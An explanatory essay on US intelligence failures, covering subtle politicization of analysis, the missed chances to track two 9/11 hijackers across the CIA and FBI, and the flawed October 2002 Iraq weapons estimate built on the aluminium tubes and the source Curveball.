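An investigator who asks analysts whether anyone pressured them will probably hear about orders and threats. Subtle pressure is much harder to detect by asking. An analyst who has learned which drafts get sent back may stop writing them, so there is no dispute to report. Analysts may also not notice that they have shaded a judgment, or may not want to admit it. Each person also sees only a small part of the process.

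In an invented example, an analyst judges that there is a 30% chance that a foreign government is building a secret weapon. Five reviewers read the draft in turn. They all know that the president has been giving speeches about the weapon, and each makes the wording a little firmer, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. The odds start at 30 to 70, or about 0.43 to 1. The five changes together multiply them by about 7.6, which raises them to about 3.25 to 1, or a 76% chance.

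The chance rises from 30% to 39%, 49%, 59%, 68% and finally 76%. No reviewer moves it by more than about ten percentage points, and each could defend the change as a matter of judgment. All five could truthfully say that nobody had pressured them. The original analyst might complain, but would have no order to point to. Most of the distortion comes from all five leaning the same way. If three reviewers had raised the odds by that factor and two had lowered them by it, the final figure would have been only 39%.

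If Gates had visited this invented agency branch by branch, he would have heard the same answers as in an agency where the rumours were baseless. Comparing drafts is more informative, and the documents that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence released in 1991 included a chart of three successive drafts of a 1981 estimate on terrorism. But even a comparison like that shows only how the text changed, not whether the changes were justified. If each of the five reviewers had contributed new evidence that justified raising the odds by half, 76% would be the right answer.

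### When a disagreement is only a disagreement

A definition that covers tacit signals and firmer wording can seem to fit any argument between an analyst and an editor. Gates complained that charges of politicization were easy to make but took great effort to disprove. Warner (2019), in *Politicization and Advantage*, adds that politicians sometimes make the charge to gain an advantage in a policy debate. In 1992 Congress wrote into law that intelligence should be objective and "independent of political considerations", but that standard includes no test for recognizing a violation.

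In SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, Rovner reserves the term "politicization" for sharp departures from normal relations between analysts and officials that are linked to someone's policy preferences. Everyday contact between the two does not count. His theory also predicts that pressure should appear when leaders have publicly committed to a disputed policy, which historians can check.

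Another test, which both sides used in 1991, is whether a judgment changed without new evidence. Gates's accusers said that the CIA had reversed its view of Soviet prospects in Iran on the same evidence, and Gates replied that there were new reports of Iranian interest in better relations with Moscow. A third test is whether reviewers demanded as much proof for welcome conclusions as for unwelcome ones. If nearly every change over several years brought papers closer to what leaders wanted, that would be suspicious even if each change looked reasonable.

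But leaders who press analysts to change a judgment are sometimes right. In the late 1960s, CIA economists insisted that North Vietnam was not shipping arms through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville, even as signs to the contrary accumulated. President Nixon suspected them of slanting their reports. In 1970, Cambodian officers who had overthrown the country's ruler produced proof of the shipments. Warner reports that some of the CIA participants later told an agency historian that they had been determined not to give the Pentagon or the White House an excuse to widen the war. An investigator who looked only at who was pressing whom would have blamed the White House, although it was pushing the economists towards the correct answer.

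## Information that was not joined up before September 11, 2001

American agencies failed before September 11, 2001, because nobody who might have made a judgment had all the evidence. This failure came at an earlier stage than the disputes over Vietnam, Soviet bombers and the attempt on the pope's life, which were about how to word a judgment. On the day of the attacks, 19 members of al Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's terrorist organization, hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi were among the hijackers who crashed American Airlines Flight 77 into the Pentagon. The CIA had known since January 2000 that Mihdhar had an American visa, and since March 2000 that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles.

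The most detailed account of their trail is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2006), which gives most of the officials invented first names, such as Dwight and Donna. Its investigators had limited access to CIA staff and documents, and most witnesses said they remembered little. As a result, much of the account comes from emails and computer records of who opened which file.

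### From Kuala Lumpur to Los Angeles

In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, analysed messages linked to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. It learned that an "operational cadre", including people named Nawaf, Khalid and Salem, planned to travel to Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, in early January. The NSA sent this information to the CIA, FBI headquarters and the FBI's Washington and New York offices. The NSA's own database had enough information to identify Nawaf as Nawaf al-Hazmi, but nobody asked the agency to search it.

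The CIA identified Khalid as Khalid al-Mihdhar and obtained a copy of his Saudi passport, which contained a multiple-entry US visa. He had told the consulate he was going to New York. Dwight, an FBI agent on loan to the CIA's Bin Laden unit, read the cables and at about 9:30 a.m. began drafting a message to tell the FBI. Only the unit's supervisors could release such messages. At about 4 p.m. a CIA desk officer added a note asking Dwight to "hold off" for now, on the instructions of the unit's deputy chief, John.

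About three hours later, the same desk officer told CIA stations abroad that Mihdhar's travel documents had gone "to the FBI for further investigation". Nobody has found any other evidence that they had. Records show that John read the underlying cables that day, but not that he opened Dwight's draft. The following week, Dwight emailed John to ask whether the draft was "a no go" or whether he should rewrite it. The CIA could not find a reply, and in mid-February the draft was still in the computer system. John, Dwight and the desk officer all said they remembered nothing about it, so it is still unclear why the draft never went out.

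A CIA officer posted to FBI headquarters told two FBI supervisors about the gathering in Malaysia. He then listed in an email exactly what he had told them, in case the FBI complained later. The email does not mention the visa, although he had read about it in three cables. The two supervisors insisted that they would have recognized the importance of a visa, but the email is better evidence that they never heard about it. The visa's importance is easier to see after the attacks, and four FBI employees on loan to the CIA had each opened a cable or draft that mentioned it, yet none of them remembered noticing.

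Mihdhar, Hazmi and a third man flew to Bangkok on 8 January, and the CIA lost them. The political scientist Amy Zegart writes in *9/11* that one CIA official was still telling his bosses five days later that the men were under surveillance. In early March, CIA officers in Bangkok reported that Hazmi had gone on to Los Angeles on 15 January. Mihdhar was on the same flight, but no US agency discovered this until August 2001. Another CIA office replied that it had read the report "with interest". No one told the FBI or put either man on an American watchlist, although Thailand and other countries had put them on theirs.

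The two men moved to San Diego and used their real names for credit cards and telephone listings. In May 2000 they rented rooms in the home of an FBI informant, but the FBI did not know who they were.

### The photographs and the New York meeting

In October 2000 al Qaeda bombed the American destroyer USS Cole in the Yemeni port of Aden. The FBI's New York office led the investigation and badly wanted to find the supposed mastermind, known as Khallad. In January 2001 the CIA showed photographs from Kuala Lumpur to a source it shared with the FBI, and he identified one of the men as Khallad. An FBI officer attended most of the session but apparently did not learn of the identification. The CIA recorded it in an internal cable but left it out of the edited reports it sent to other agencies. FBI agents wrongly believed that those reports contained everything of substance the source had said.

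The man the source pointed to was actually Hazmi. But Khallad had also been in Kuala Lumpur, and was the third man on the flight to Bangkok. Even the mistaken identification would have given the New York agents a reason to investigate the right group.

By May 2001 John was working at FBI headquarters, on loan from the CIA. He reopened the cable about Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles and wrote to Peter, a CIA analyst, that "something bad was definitely up". He also gave three of the photographs to Donna, an FBI analyst on the Cole case, who wanted to know whether they showed another suspect, Fahd al-Quso. She said nobody told her about the visa, the Los Angeles flight or Khallad. John said he would not have mentioned Khallad, because he had not confirmed the identification and considered it "speculative".

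On 11 June Donna went to New York with Peter and Mary, an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, to meet the Cole agents. Towards the end of the meeting, Donna showed the agents the photographs. They asked who the men were, why someone had been following them and whether there were more pictures. Peter volunteered that Mihdhar had a Saudi passport. According to *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* (Grewe, 2004), a staff study for the 9/11 Commission, Peter knew much more but believed an analyst had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Donna assumed he would have spoken up if he had known the answers.

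Scott, one of the Cole agents, remembered a fierce argument in which Donna refused to say more because of "the wall". Donna, Mary and Peter remembered a calm meeting, though Donna agreed that things became heated after Mary and Peter had left. Donna was withholding NSA reports she had found that connected Mihdhar with the facility in the Middle East. The NSA had originally sent these reports to the FBI's New York office, and they carried a warning not to show them to criminal investigators without permission. Donna did not ask for permission until 27 August, although the NSA usually answered such requests within five business days.

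### The wall

The wall was the set of rules and habits that kept intelligence information from criminal investigators. It grew out of the scandals of the 1970s, when Congress learned that the FBI had illegally spied on Americans. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) created a special court to approve surveillance of foreign powers and their agents inside the United States. The government did not have to show that the target had committed a crime, as it would for an ordinary warrant, so prosecutors might be tempted to use the new court as a short cut. Judges therefore required that foreign intelligence be the "primary purpose" of the surveillance. If prosecution became the main purpose, the government could lose both the wiretap and the evidence from it. (Congress relaxed this test in October 2001.)

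FBI agents consulted prosecutors so often in the case of Aldrich Ames, the Russian spy inside the CIA, that the Justice Department's intelligence lawyers grew worried and wanted to approve all such contacts in future. Attorney General Janet Reno rejected this idea in the procedures she issued in July 1995. The procedures required the FBI to notify the department's Criminal Division when an intelligence investigation found signs of a significant federal crime, and they restricted only the advice that prosecutors could give in return. As Grewe points out, they did not apply to information from the CIA or NSA and put no limits on what FBI agents could tell one another.

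Agents behaved as though Reno had approved the stricter version. The intelligence lawyers continued to control agents' contact with prosecutors, and the FBI let them. The FBI's deputy director, who also misread the 1995 procedures, had told agents that talking to prosecutors without the lawyers' permission was a "career stopper". Three official reports in three years found that the procedures were not working as intended. In 1997 a working group considered asking Reno to reissue them, but saw little point in a memo that would only repeat her earlier instructions.

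The restrictions then became tighter. In 2000 the Justice Department told the FISA court about many errors in earlier applications, including some about whether a parallel criminal case existed. The court responded by barring anyone from sharing material from bin Laden wiretaps with criminal agents without its permission, and everyone who saw the material had to sign a form acknowledging this. One FBI supervisor called the form "a contempt letter". The NSA found it too laborious to work out which of its reports drew on restricted wiretaps, so it put warnings on all its bin Laden reports from the end of 1999 and on all its counterterrorism reports from late 2000. The reports on Mihdhar had the warning even though they did not come from FISA surveillance.

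John Ashcroft, the Attorney General in 2001, blamed the 1995 procedures for that summer's failures. Grewe answered that the procedures did not cover any of the information about Mihdhar and Hazmi, and that reading of the text is convincing. (Ashcroft's supporters had some reason to be wary of it, because Jamie Gorelick, Reno's deputy in 1995, was a member of the commission Grewe worked for.) But an agent who thinks sharing a report could end his career will keep it to himself even if he has misread the procedures.

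### The search for Mihdhar

In the spring of 2001, CIA managers had asked Mary to study the Malaysia meeting in her spare time. On 13 July John found the cable that named Khallad. He told the managers, "This is important", and asked whether they could send the information to the FBI. They sent it on 30 August. On 21 August Mary found the cable about Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles and checked with a customs officer, who found that Mihdhar had entered the country again on 4 July and had not left. Mary told Donna the next day. On 24 August the State Department put both men on its watchlist, but they were already in the country.

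Donna telephoned the New York office on 23 August to say it should look for Mihdhar quickly, but she then marked her written request "routine", the lowest level of urgency. When the request reached Scott, he asked to treat the search as part of the Cole investigation, which would have provided more agents and faster subpoenas. Donna told him to delete his copy because it included NSA information. By her account, an FBI lawyer agreed that only intelligence agents could take part in the search. Scott wrote to her on 29 August that "someday someone will die" and the public would not understand why the FBI had held back. According to Grewe, the NSA had already given permission to share its reports, and no rule prevented Scott from joining the search.

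The New York office gave the search to one fairly new agent who had never run an intelligence investigation. He was busy with another case until 4 September. He then contacted Marriott hotels in New York, because Mihdhar had named a Marriott as his destination, and looked for both men in a commercial database. He found nothing, although the FBI found records on Hazmi in the same database after the attacks. He also failed to notice that Mihdhar had lied on his latest visa application by saying he had never been to the United States. On 10 September the agent drafted a request for the Los Angeles office to check hotel and airline records, and the request went out the next day.

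### Phoenix and Minneapolis

On 10 July 2001 Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, wrote a memorandum warning that potential terrorists might be training in aviation in the United States. FBI headquarters assigned it to its Radical Fundamentalist Unit and then to its bin Laden unit, but neither acted on the warning before the attacks. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General mainly blamed a poor system for assigning work and a shortage of analysts who could look beyond individual cases.

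On 15 August the FBI in Minneapolis heard about Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to "take off and land" a Boeing 747. The agent on the case suspected Moussaoui was planning a hijacking. Immigration officers arrested him the next day for overstaying his visa, and the agent wanted to search his laptop and papers.

An ordinary search warrant required probable cause to believe a crime had occurred. A local prosecutor, given a hypothetical version of the facts, said they came close to that standard, but headquarters thought they fell short. The agent therefore sought a FISA warrant, which required linking Moussaoui to a foreign power or terrorist group. Headquarters also told Minneapolis not to open a criminal investigation, in case it made the FISA court less willing to approve a warrant. Grewe found nothing in the law or the 1995 procedures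 that required this.

Agents asked the CIA and FBI offices in Europe for information linking Moussaoui to a foreign power. French officials supplied some, but headquarters decided it was still not enough for a FISA warrant. At that point the agents could have gone back to the prosecutor without jeopardizing anything, but they later said this had not occurred to them. Headquarters planned to deport Moussaoui instead.

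The Phoenix memorandum had passed through the Radical Fundamentalist Unit, the headquarters unit that handled Moussaoui's case, only weeks before the Minneapolis field office asked for help. Apparently nobody working on the case connected it to the memorandum.

### Why the information did not reach the right people

Formal secrecy rules explain less of this than one might expect. The CIA's Bin Laden unit sent more than 1,000 messages like Dwight's between July 1999 and the attacks, most of them to the FBI. Information about the two hijackers had also circulated widely inside the CIA. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007) found that 50 to 60 people had read at least one cable about them. According to CBS News, the report called this "a systemic breakdown" and said there had been no coherent watchlisting programme.

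With so many readers, each could assume that somebody else had told the FBI. The desk officer's false statement that the FBI had Mihdhar's documents made that assumption even easier. Mary read that statement in July 2001, the same day she found a cable about his visa. A rule did stop Dwight and his FBI colleagues at the CIA from passing on what they read without permission, even by telephone, so one unanswered email was enough to keep the FBI from learning about the visa.

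Nobody had clearly defined the job of the FBI employees on loan to the CIA. Some CIA officers expected them to pick out whatever the FBI needed, and called one of them a "mole". The employees said this was not their job, and that CIA colleagues would not have trusted them if it had been. In New York, a CIA officer printed out relevant reports and left them in a secure room for FBI agents to read. The agents thought he would bring them anything important. He and a CIA employee in the Bin Laden unit told investigators that it was not their job to "spoon feed" the FBI.

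Zegart, in *Spying Blind*, counts 23 opportunities that the CIA and FBI missed to disrupt the plot. The Justice Department's inspector general lists only five, but these are limited to the FBI's chances to learn about Mihdhar and Hazmi. Zegart attributes the failures to resistance to change inside the agencies, the self-interest of politicians and officials, and the fragmented structure of American government. The evidence about the employees on loan fits her account well, since two organizations with different habits had exchanged staff without agreeing on what the staff should do.

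Overload was also a factor. In January 2000 both agencies were on alert for attacks around the new millennium, and Donna later described the photographs as "another piece of a thousand things coming in". That is a reasonable excuse for missing one cable during the alert, but a weaker one for taking seven weeks to answer John's July 2001 request, since he had explained why the information mattered.

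By then, general warnings were reaching senior officials. According to the 9/11 Commission, in May 2001 they received reports with headings such as "Bin Ladin network's plans advancing", and the FBI received a tip about planned attacks on London, Boston and New York. The CIA briefed Ashcroft about al Qaeda on 15 May, the same day that John reopened the cable about Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. On 6 August, President George W. Bush's daily intelligence brief included an item headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US".

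These warnings did not identify the attackers or the time of the attack. John had names, but the July threat reports led him to worry about an attack in Southeast Asia. A senior official could have asked the CIA which al Qaeda suspects had American visas. Mary learned the same day she asked that Mihdhar was in the country, so the official's question might have produced both names months earlier.

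According to Truthdig's *CIA Report Blames Tenet for 9/11 Failure*, the CIA's inspector general blamed the agency's director, George Tenet, for the lack of a strategy against al Qaeda, and Tenet called the charge "flat wrong". In the CIA's *Joint Response to OIG Report*, some of the criticized officers replied that the review used evidence selectively and that nearly every charge they had been able to check had serious problems. They initially had ten days to respond to an investigation that had taken years.

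### What sharing could have changed

Anyone who reads these files today knows which cables to look for. Zegart answers the charge of hindsight by citing a dozen studies of US intelligence and counterterrorism published between 1991 and 2001. In her 2007 post *9/11*, she says she traced what happened to all 340 of their recommendations. This is good evidence that people could see the agencies' weaknesses before the attacks, but it does not show that any particular cable should have stood out. For the visa information, the best evidence that it did is Dwight's draft. He saw that the FBI needed to know and started writing within hours of the CIA circulating the cables, twenty months before the attacks.

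The objection is stronger for the Phoenix memorandum, which described a possibility and gave no date or target. The real clues were also harder to combine than the three clues in the invented example of separate offices, because they did not obviously concern the same event. An analyst who had the memorandum, Moussaoui's file and the cables on Mihdhar might well have suspected a hijacking, but would still have had to guess that the men were working together. In 1973 there had been an army for satellites to photograph, whereas the 9/11 Commission noted that the 2001 attackers would not have filled a platoon.

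Sharing information would have helped most in January 2000. If the FBI had received Dwight's message, it could have asked immigration officers to watch for Mihdhar and might have met both men at the airport in Los Angeles. It could then have followed them for months in San Diego, where their landlord was already one of its informants, and might have found other hijackers.

By late August 2001, there was much less time to find Mihdhar. On the night of the attacks, the FBI found his correct San Diego address within hours by searching public records, according to Zegart's findings in The American Spectator's *How It Happened*. This shows how little effort had gone into the earlier search. But Mihdhar had left San Diego in June 2000 and later returned to the country through New York, so the address would have been only a starting point.

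If agents had found him, they could probably have detained him for his false visa application. It is hard to say whether that would have stopped the other hijackers. Moussaoui had been in custody for 26 days at the time of the attacks, and no one had searched his laptop.

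## The Iraq weapons estimate of October 2002

In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. American troops invaded the following March and found no stockpiles or nuclear programme. The WMD Commission's staff could read every document the agencies had used, and its *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) traced the origins of the error.

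### Three weeks in September

In November 1990 the agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered that its programme had been far larger than any intelligence service had supposed, and analysts did not want to be fooled again. After UN inspections ended in 1998, the agencies received little new information. In December 2000 they still saw no major steps to revive the nuclear programme. They had never written a National Intelligence Estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons programmes, according to the Senate intelligence committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* (2004).

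On 9 September 2002, with Congress debating military action, Senator Richard Durbin asked for the estimate within three weeks. Such estimates normally take several months. The agencies' representatives settled the text in a single long meeting, and an expert committee on nuclear intelligence never managed to meet about the most disputed evidence. Some of the haste was avoidable, because the Senate committee's chairman had made a related request in July that the CIA's congressional office did not pass to the officers who would have done the work. The commission concluded that the deadline had little effect on the judgments, which seems right because analysts had made the main mistakes before September.

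The estimate ran to 90 pages, about twice the usual length, and opened with a summary called the key judgments. In it, the agencies wrote that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade unless it was stopped. They put the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 metric tons, "much of it added in the last year", and described mobile factories for biological agents. Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints the confidence levels. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and moderate confidence that it had no nuclear weapon yet but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. They also admitted on the first page of *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) that they lacked "specific information on many key aspects" of Iraq's weapons programmes, which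 is hard to reconcile with high confidence.

Earlier assessments had been milder. Analysts had written that Iraq *could* have biological weapons, and that it held 10 to 100 tons of chemical agents but had not restarted large-scale production. They changed their minds mostly because of a shipment of aluminium tubes, the claims of one Iraqi émigré, and satellite photographs of trucks.

### The aluminium tubes

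A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a tube, called a rotor, so fast that the heavier isotope drifts towards the wall. In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy thousands of tubes, 81 millimetres across, made of a strong aluminium alloy. The CIA thought they were rotors. The Energy Department, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were bodies for an artillery rocket, the Nasser 81. Iraq had told international inspectors in 1996 that it used this alloy in the rocket, and the tubes it now wanted had exactly the same dimensions as the rocket's tubes, including wall thickness.

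The CIA had some reason to discount the rocket explanation, because the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the official experts on conventional weapons, called it "highly unlikely". But the center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81. The Energy Department had published them in August 2001, but the analysts said they had never received the paper. They also did not know the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. A CIA officer suggested tracking those down, but in early September 2002 the agency rejected the idea on the grounds that it had already concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges.

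The evidence was more evenly balanced on whether the tubes would work in a centrifuge. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that centrifuges made from them could enrich uranium, but poorly. A prototype that Iraq had built with German help before the Gulf War had four to five times the capacity. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker machines to make one bomb a year, and it was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Energy Department noted that no country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run that many. CIA analysts replied that Iraq would build what it could, and that crude aluminium designs were the only ones it had managed without extensive foreign help. This was a fair argument, though one of the designs they cited had never worked beyond a pilot plant.

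Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. CIA and Army analysts called this a cover story and took it as a further sign of a hidden nuclear purpose. But Iraq would have said this whether it was building rockets or centrifuges, so the statement was not evidence for either. The commission wrote that in some quarters the centrifuge theory had become one that "literally could not be disproved".

The CIA's view prevailed partly by vote. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the NSA and the agency that analyses satellite imagery all sided with it at the September meeting, though the NSA and the imagery agency had no special knowledge of centrifuges. One senior official complained that on these estimates the "FBI has the same vote as the DOE [Department of Energy]".

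The Energy Department also weakened its own dissent by agreeing that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme, though it relied on other evidence, including attempts to buy magnets and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The CIA and DIA said they would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes.

| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was the other evidence enough alone? | Was Iraq reviving its programme? |
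|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and DIA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Energy Department | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | No | No | Not shown |

Anyone who accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and the CIA's view of everything else would have agreed with the State Department, which was closest to the truth. The key judgments mentioned the Energy Department's disagreement in parentheses, but readers had to work out that the majority agreed on the conclusion but not on the reasons for it.

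### Curveball

In early 2000 German intelligence began passing on reports from an Iraqi chemical engineer whom the Americans code-named Curveball. (The published *Case Study* refers only to "a foreign service".) He said that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants to evade inspectors. The Germans would not let American intelligence officers question him, saying that he refused to speak to Americans and knew no English. They sent their notes to the Defense HUMINT Service, the branch of the DIA that handles human sources, which had circulated almost 100 reports by September 2001. The service did not try to verify his credibility. Its officials considered themselves a "conduit" and left that to analysts, who could judge whether the plants he described would work but had no way to tell whether he had ever seen one.

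There were warnings that Curveball might be unreliable. In May 2000 an American on loan to the CIA met him once, to check him for signs of exposure to a biological agent. The result was inconclusive, but the visitor noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and had a bad hangover. In 2001 the Germans reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him. Another allied service wrote in April 2002 that it was inclined to believe much of what he said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that he said the mobile plants took. Analysts speculated that the wall was temporary and that the Iraqis had put it up to deceive anyone studying such images.

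The CIA's weapons analysts knew about these problems, but the agency did not share the reports on his handling with analysts elsewhere. The estimate described him as "credible", which apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible.

Around the time analysts finished the estimate, the head of the CIA division that dealt with the Germans took a German intelligence officer to lunch and asked again for access to Curveball. By the division chief's account, the officer said that Curveball was "crazy", had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that Germany would deny all this if asked. The division chief passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed there was plenty of other evidence. The officers who dealt with the Germans therefore distrusted Curveball but didn't know how much depended on him, which the weapons analysts who trusted him did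 know.

The two sides met on 19 December. A senior officer from the division argued that nobody had properly checked Curveball, and a weapons analyst defended him. An assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, had called the meeting. The assistant deferred to the analyst and played down the doubts in his written summary. On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims in a speech to the UN Security Council.

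The division chief says he warned McLaughlin before the speech and mentioned the problem to George Tenet, the CIA director, by telephone the night before. McLaughlin does not remember such a warning, and Tenet denies that Curveball came up. Surviving emails confirm that the division was worried in December and January, but do not establish what was said in conversation. The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard some version of the doubts, but found no evidence that anyone told Powell.

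After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme began there. He had also said he was present at an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, when he was abroad. The CIA questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. The agency withdrew his reports in May, although managers had resisted analysts who reached the same conclusion months earlier. The CIA suspected that he had lied to gain asylum.

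### Sources that readers could not tell apart

The agencies said their information on the mobile factories came from multiple sources. There were four, and the three besides Curveball had supplied one report each. One of the three later retracted his story. Another had come through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein. In May 2002 the Defense HUMINT Service issued a notice that this man was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report or attach the notice to it, so analysts had to remember the notice and recognize the report as his. By July they were using the report again, and it went into the estimate and then into Powell's speech. An official from the service who knew about the notice attended the meetings to check the speech but did not realize that some of the material came from this source.

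(Prados (2008), in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, counts Curveball among the exile group's defectors too. The CIA's post-war investigations found no connection.)

CIA reports concealed their sources' identities so well that analysts often could not tell whether a series of reports came from several people or from one person repeating himself. One person's information could therefore look like corroboration, as in the invented example of an informant with three code names, whose single clue looks like three. The president's daily brief could mislead in the same way, since a run of short articles on one subject can feel like confirmation even if they all rely on a single source.

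One man reported on Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. Iraq kept its secret programmes strictly separate, so he was unlikely to know about all of them, and the range of his reports should have raised suspicion. But each American analyst saw only the reports on his or her own subject, so nobody noticed how wide that range was.

Foreign intelligence services made the problem worse by exchanging reports without saying where they came from. When several allied governments agreed that Iraq had these weapons, some of them were probably relying on the same people.

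One reason for the secrecy was to protect the family Curveball had left in Iraq. A CIA email sent shortly before Powell's speech warned that they would be killed if his identity came out. Telling analysts more would not have fully solved the problem, since the CIA's weapons analysts had read about his behaviour and still believed him. The secrecy did the clearest harm to people outside that small group, who had no way to discount a source they could not identify.

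### Trucks, and judgments built on judgments

In the spring of 2002, analysts saw tanker trucks at Iraqi ammunition depots in satellite photographs. Iraq had used trucks of this type to move chemical weapons in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War, so the analysts concluded that it was doing so again. They inferred from the large number of trucks that Iraq must already have issued chemical weapons to its forces, and that to do so it must have resumed production within the past year. This is why the estimate claimed that Iraq had added much of its stockpile recently.

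The commission called this "layering": building one judgment on another without carrying forward the doubts about the first. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that the trucks carry chemical weapons, 80% sure of the second step if the first is right, and 80% sure of the third if the second is right. The chance that the whole argument holds is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If there was a 20% chance that Iraq was making chemical weapons even if the argument failed, the overall chance that it was making them rises to about 61%. An analyst who treats each step as settled before taking the next will still feel 80% sure of the conclusion.

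The first step was wrong. Tanker trucks can also carry water or stand by in case of fire. After the war, the imagery agency re-examined one of the most suspicious sites and concluded that the activity there was ordinary maintenance and supply.

The apparent increase in traffic may not have been real either. In March 2002 the United States began photographing Baghdad and suspected weapons sites much more often, including some depots that had not been regular targets before. If a truck visits a depot one day in ten, a satellite that photographs the depot on 10 days will catch the truck about once, and on 30 days about three times. Some analysts did not know about the new schedule and attributed the extra sightings to increased Iraqi activity.

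Layering also linked judgments about different weapons. A senior chemical weapons analyst said that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme, until Curveball's reports pushed them back. They reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons factories, it was probably hiding chemical ones as well. Curveball's fabricated reports therefore raised confidence in two judgments that looked separate.

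### The dissents and the public version

The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research set out its main dissent at the end of the key judgments. It believed Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to maintain the relevant skills and equipment. But it considered the evidence "inadequate" to show that he was rebuilding the programme, and declined to predict when he might have a bomb. It recorded no dissent there on chemical or biological weapons, so even the most sceptical agency was only partly right.

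The State Department bureau's doubts about African uranium were much easier to miss. The main text of the estimate, on page 24, describes Iraq as "vigorously trying to procure" uranium ore and reports a possible deal with Niger. The bureau's opinion that such claims were "highly dubious" is on page 84, in an annex about the aluminium tubes. The Niger reports turned out to rest on forged documents, one of which dated a meeting Wednesday, 7 July 2000, although that day was a Friday. International inspectors recognized the forgeries immediately. The CIA could have examined copies as early as October 2002, when the bureau warned that they looked doubtful, but it took months to do so.

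The director of Air Force intelligence dissented from the judgment that Iraq's small drones were probably for spreading biological agents, because they looked better suited to reconnaissance. The agencies also suggested that Iraq might use the drones against the United States, since its buyer had ordered mapping software that covered the country. The buyer said he had mistakenly included the software in an order for autopilots. A CIA analyst checked an old version of the seller's website and found this might be true. Several analysts wanted to soften the estimate's phrase "strongly suggests", but their concerns reached Tenet only after the board approving the estimate had finished, and he left the wording unchanged.

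The unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons expressed less doubt than the secret estimate. The White House had asked for the paper in May, so work on it began before anyone requested the estimate. Officials later tried to make the two match, and phrases such as "we assess" were dropped from the public version in the process. The secret version begins, "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs". CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), the public paper, begins by stating that judgment as fact: "Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs".

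Prados compared a July draft of the public paper with the final text and found that every change strengthened the case against Iraq. He takes this as evidence of political pressure, though the commission said it had found none. The State Department bureau's dissent stayed secret until the White House released excerpts of the estimate in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

### What Iraq had, and why it looked guilty

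Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and reported before the war that they had found no evidence of stockpiles or revived programmes, according to Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*, though they could not account for some of the older weapons. In August 2003, when the American search had still found nothing, Tenet (2003) wrote in *Statement by Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet*, "We stand by the judgments in the NIE."

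The Iraq Survey Group, which led that search, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. Two trailers that looked like Curveball's mobile plants were almost certainly for making hydrogen. Rockets were the best explanation for the aluminium tubes, although some inconsistencies remained. Iraq had demanded very precise tubes from abroad while accepting rougher ones made at home, which the group attributed mainly to inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors. The agencies had been right that Iraq was building missiles with a longer range than the UN allowed, and the group believed that Saddam hoped to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended.

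Saddam had made Iraq's disarmament hard to believe. In 1991 he declared only some of his weapons, and when the inspections proved tougher than he expected, he had others destroyed in secret. Iraq therefore lacked proper records when it later needed to prove that they were gone. He wanted the UN to lift its economic sanctions, which required convincing the inspectors that he had disarmed, but he also wanted Iran to think that he might still have the weapons. So Iraq cooperated a little with the inspectors but mostly obstructed them. When his son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected in 1995, Iraq suddenly released many documents it had been hiding. These brought the inspectors closer to the truth but also made them more suspicious.

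Perhaps only six or seven senior Iraqi officials had known of the decision to halt the weapons programmes. When Saddam told his generals in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, they were surprised, and some still believed that he had kept a reserve. An American spy among those generals might well have confirmed the estimate.

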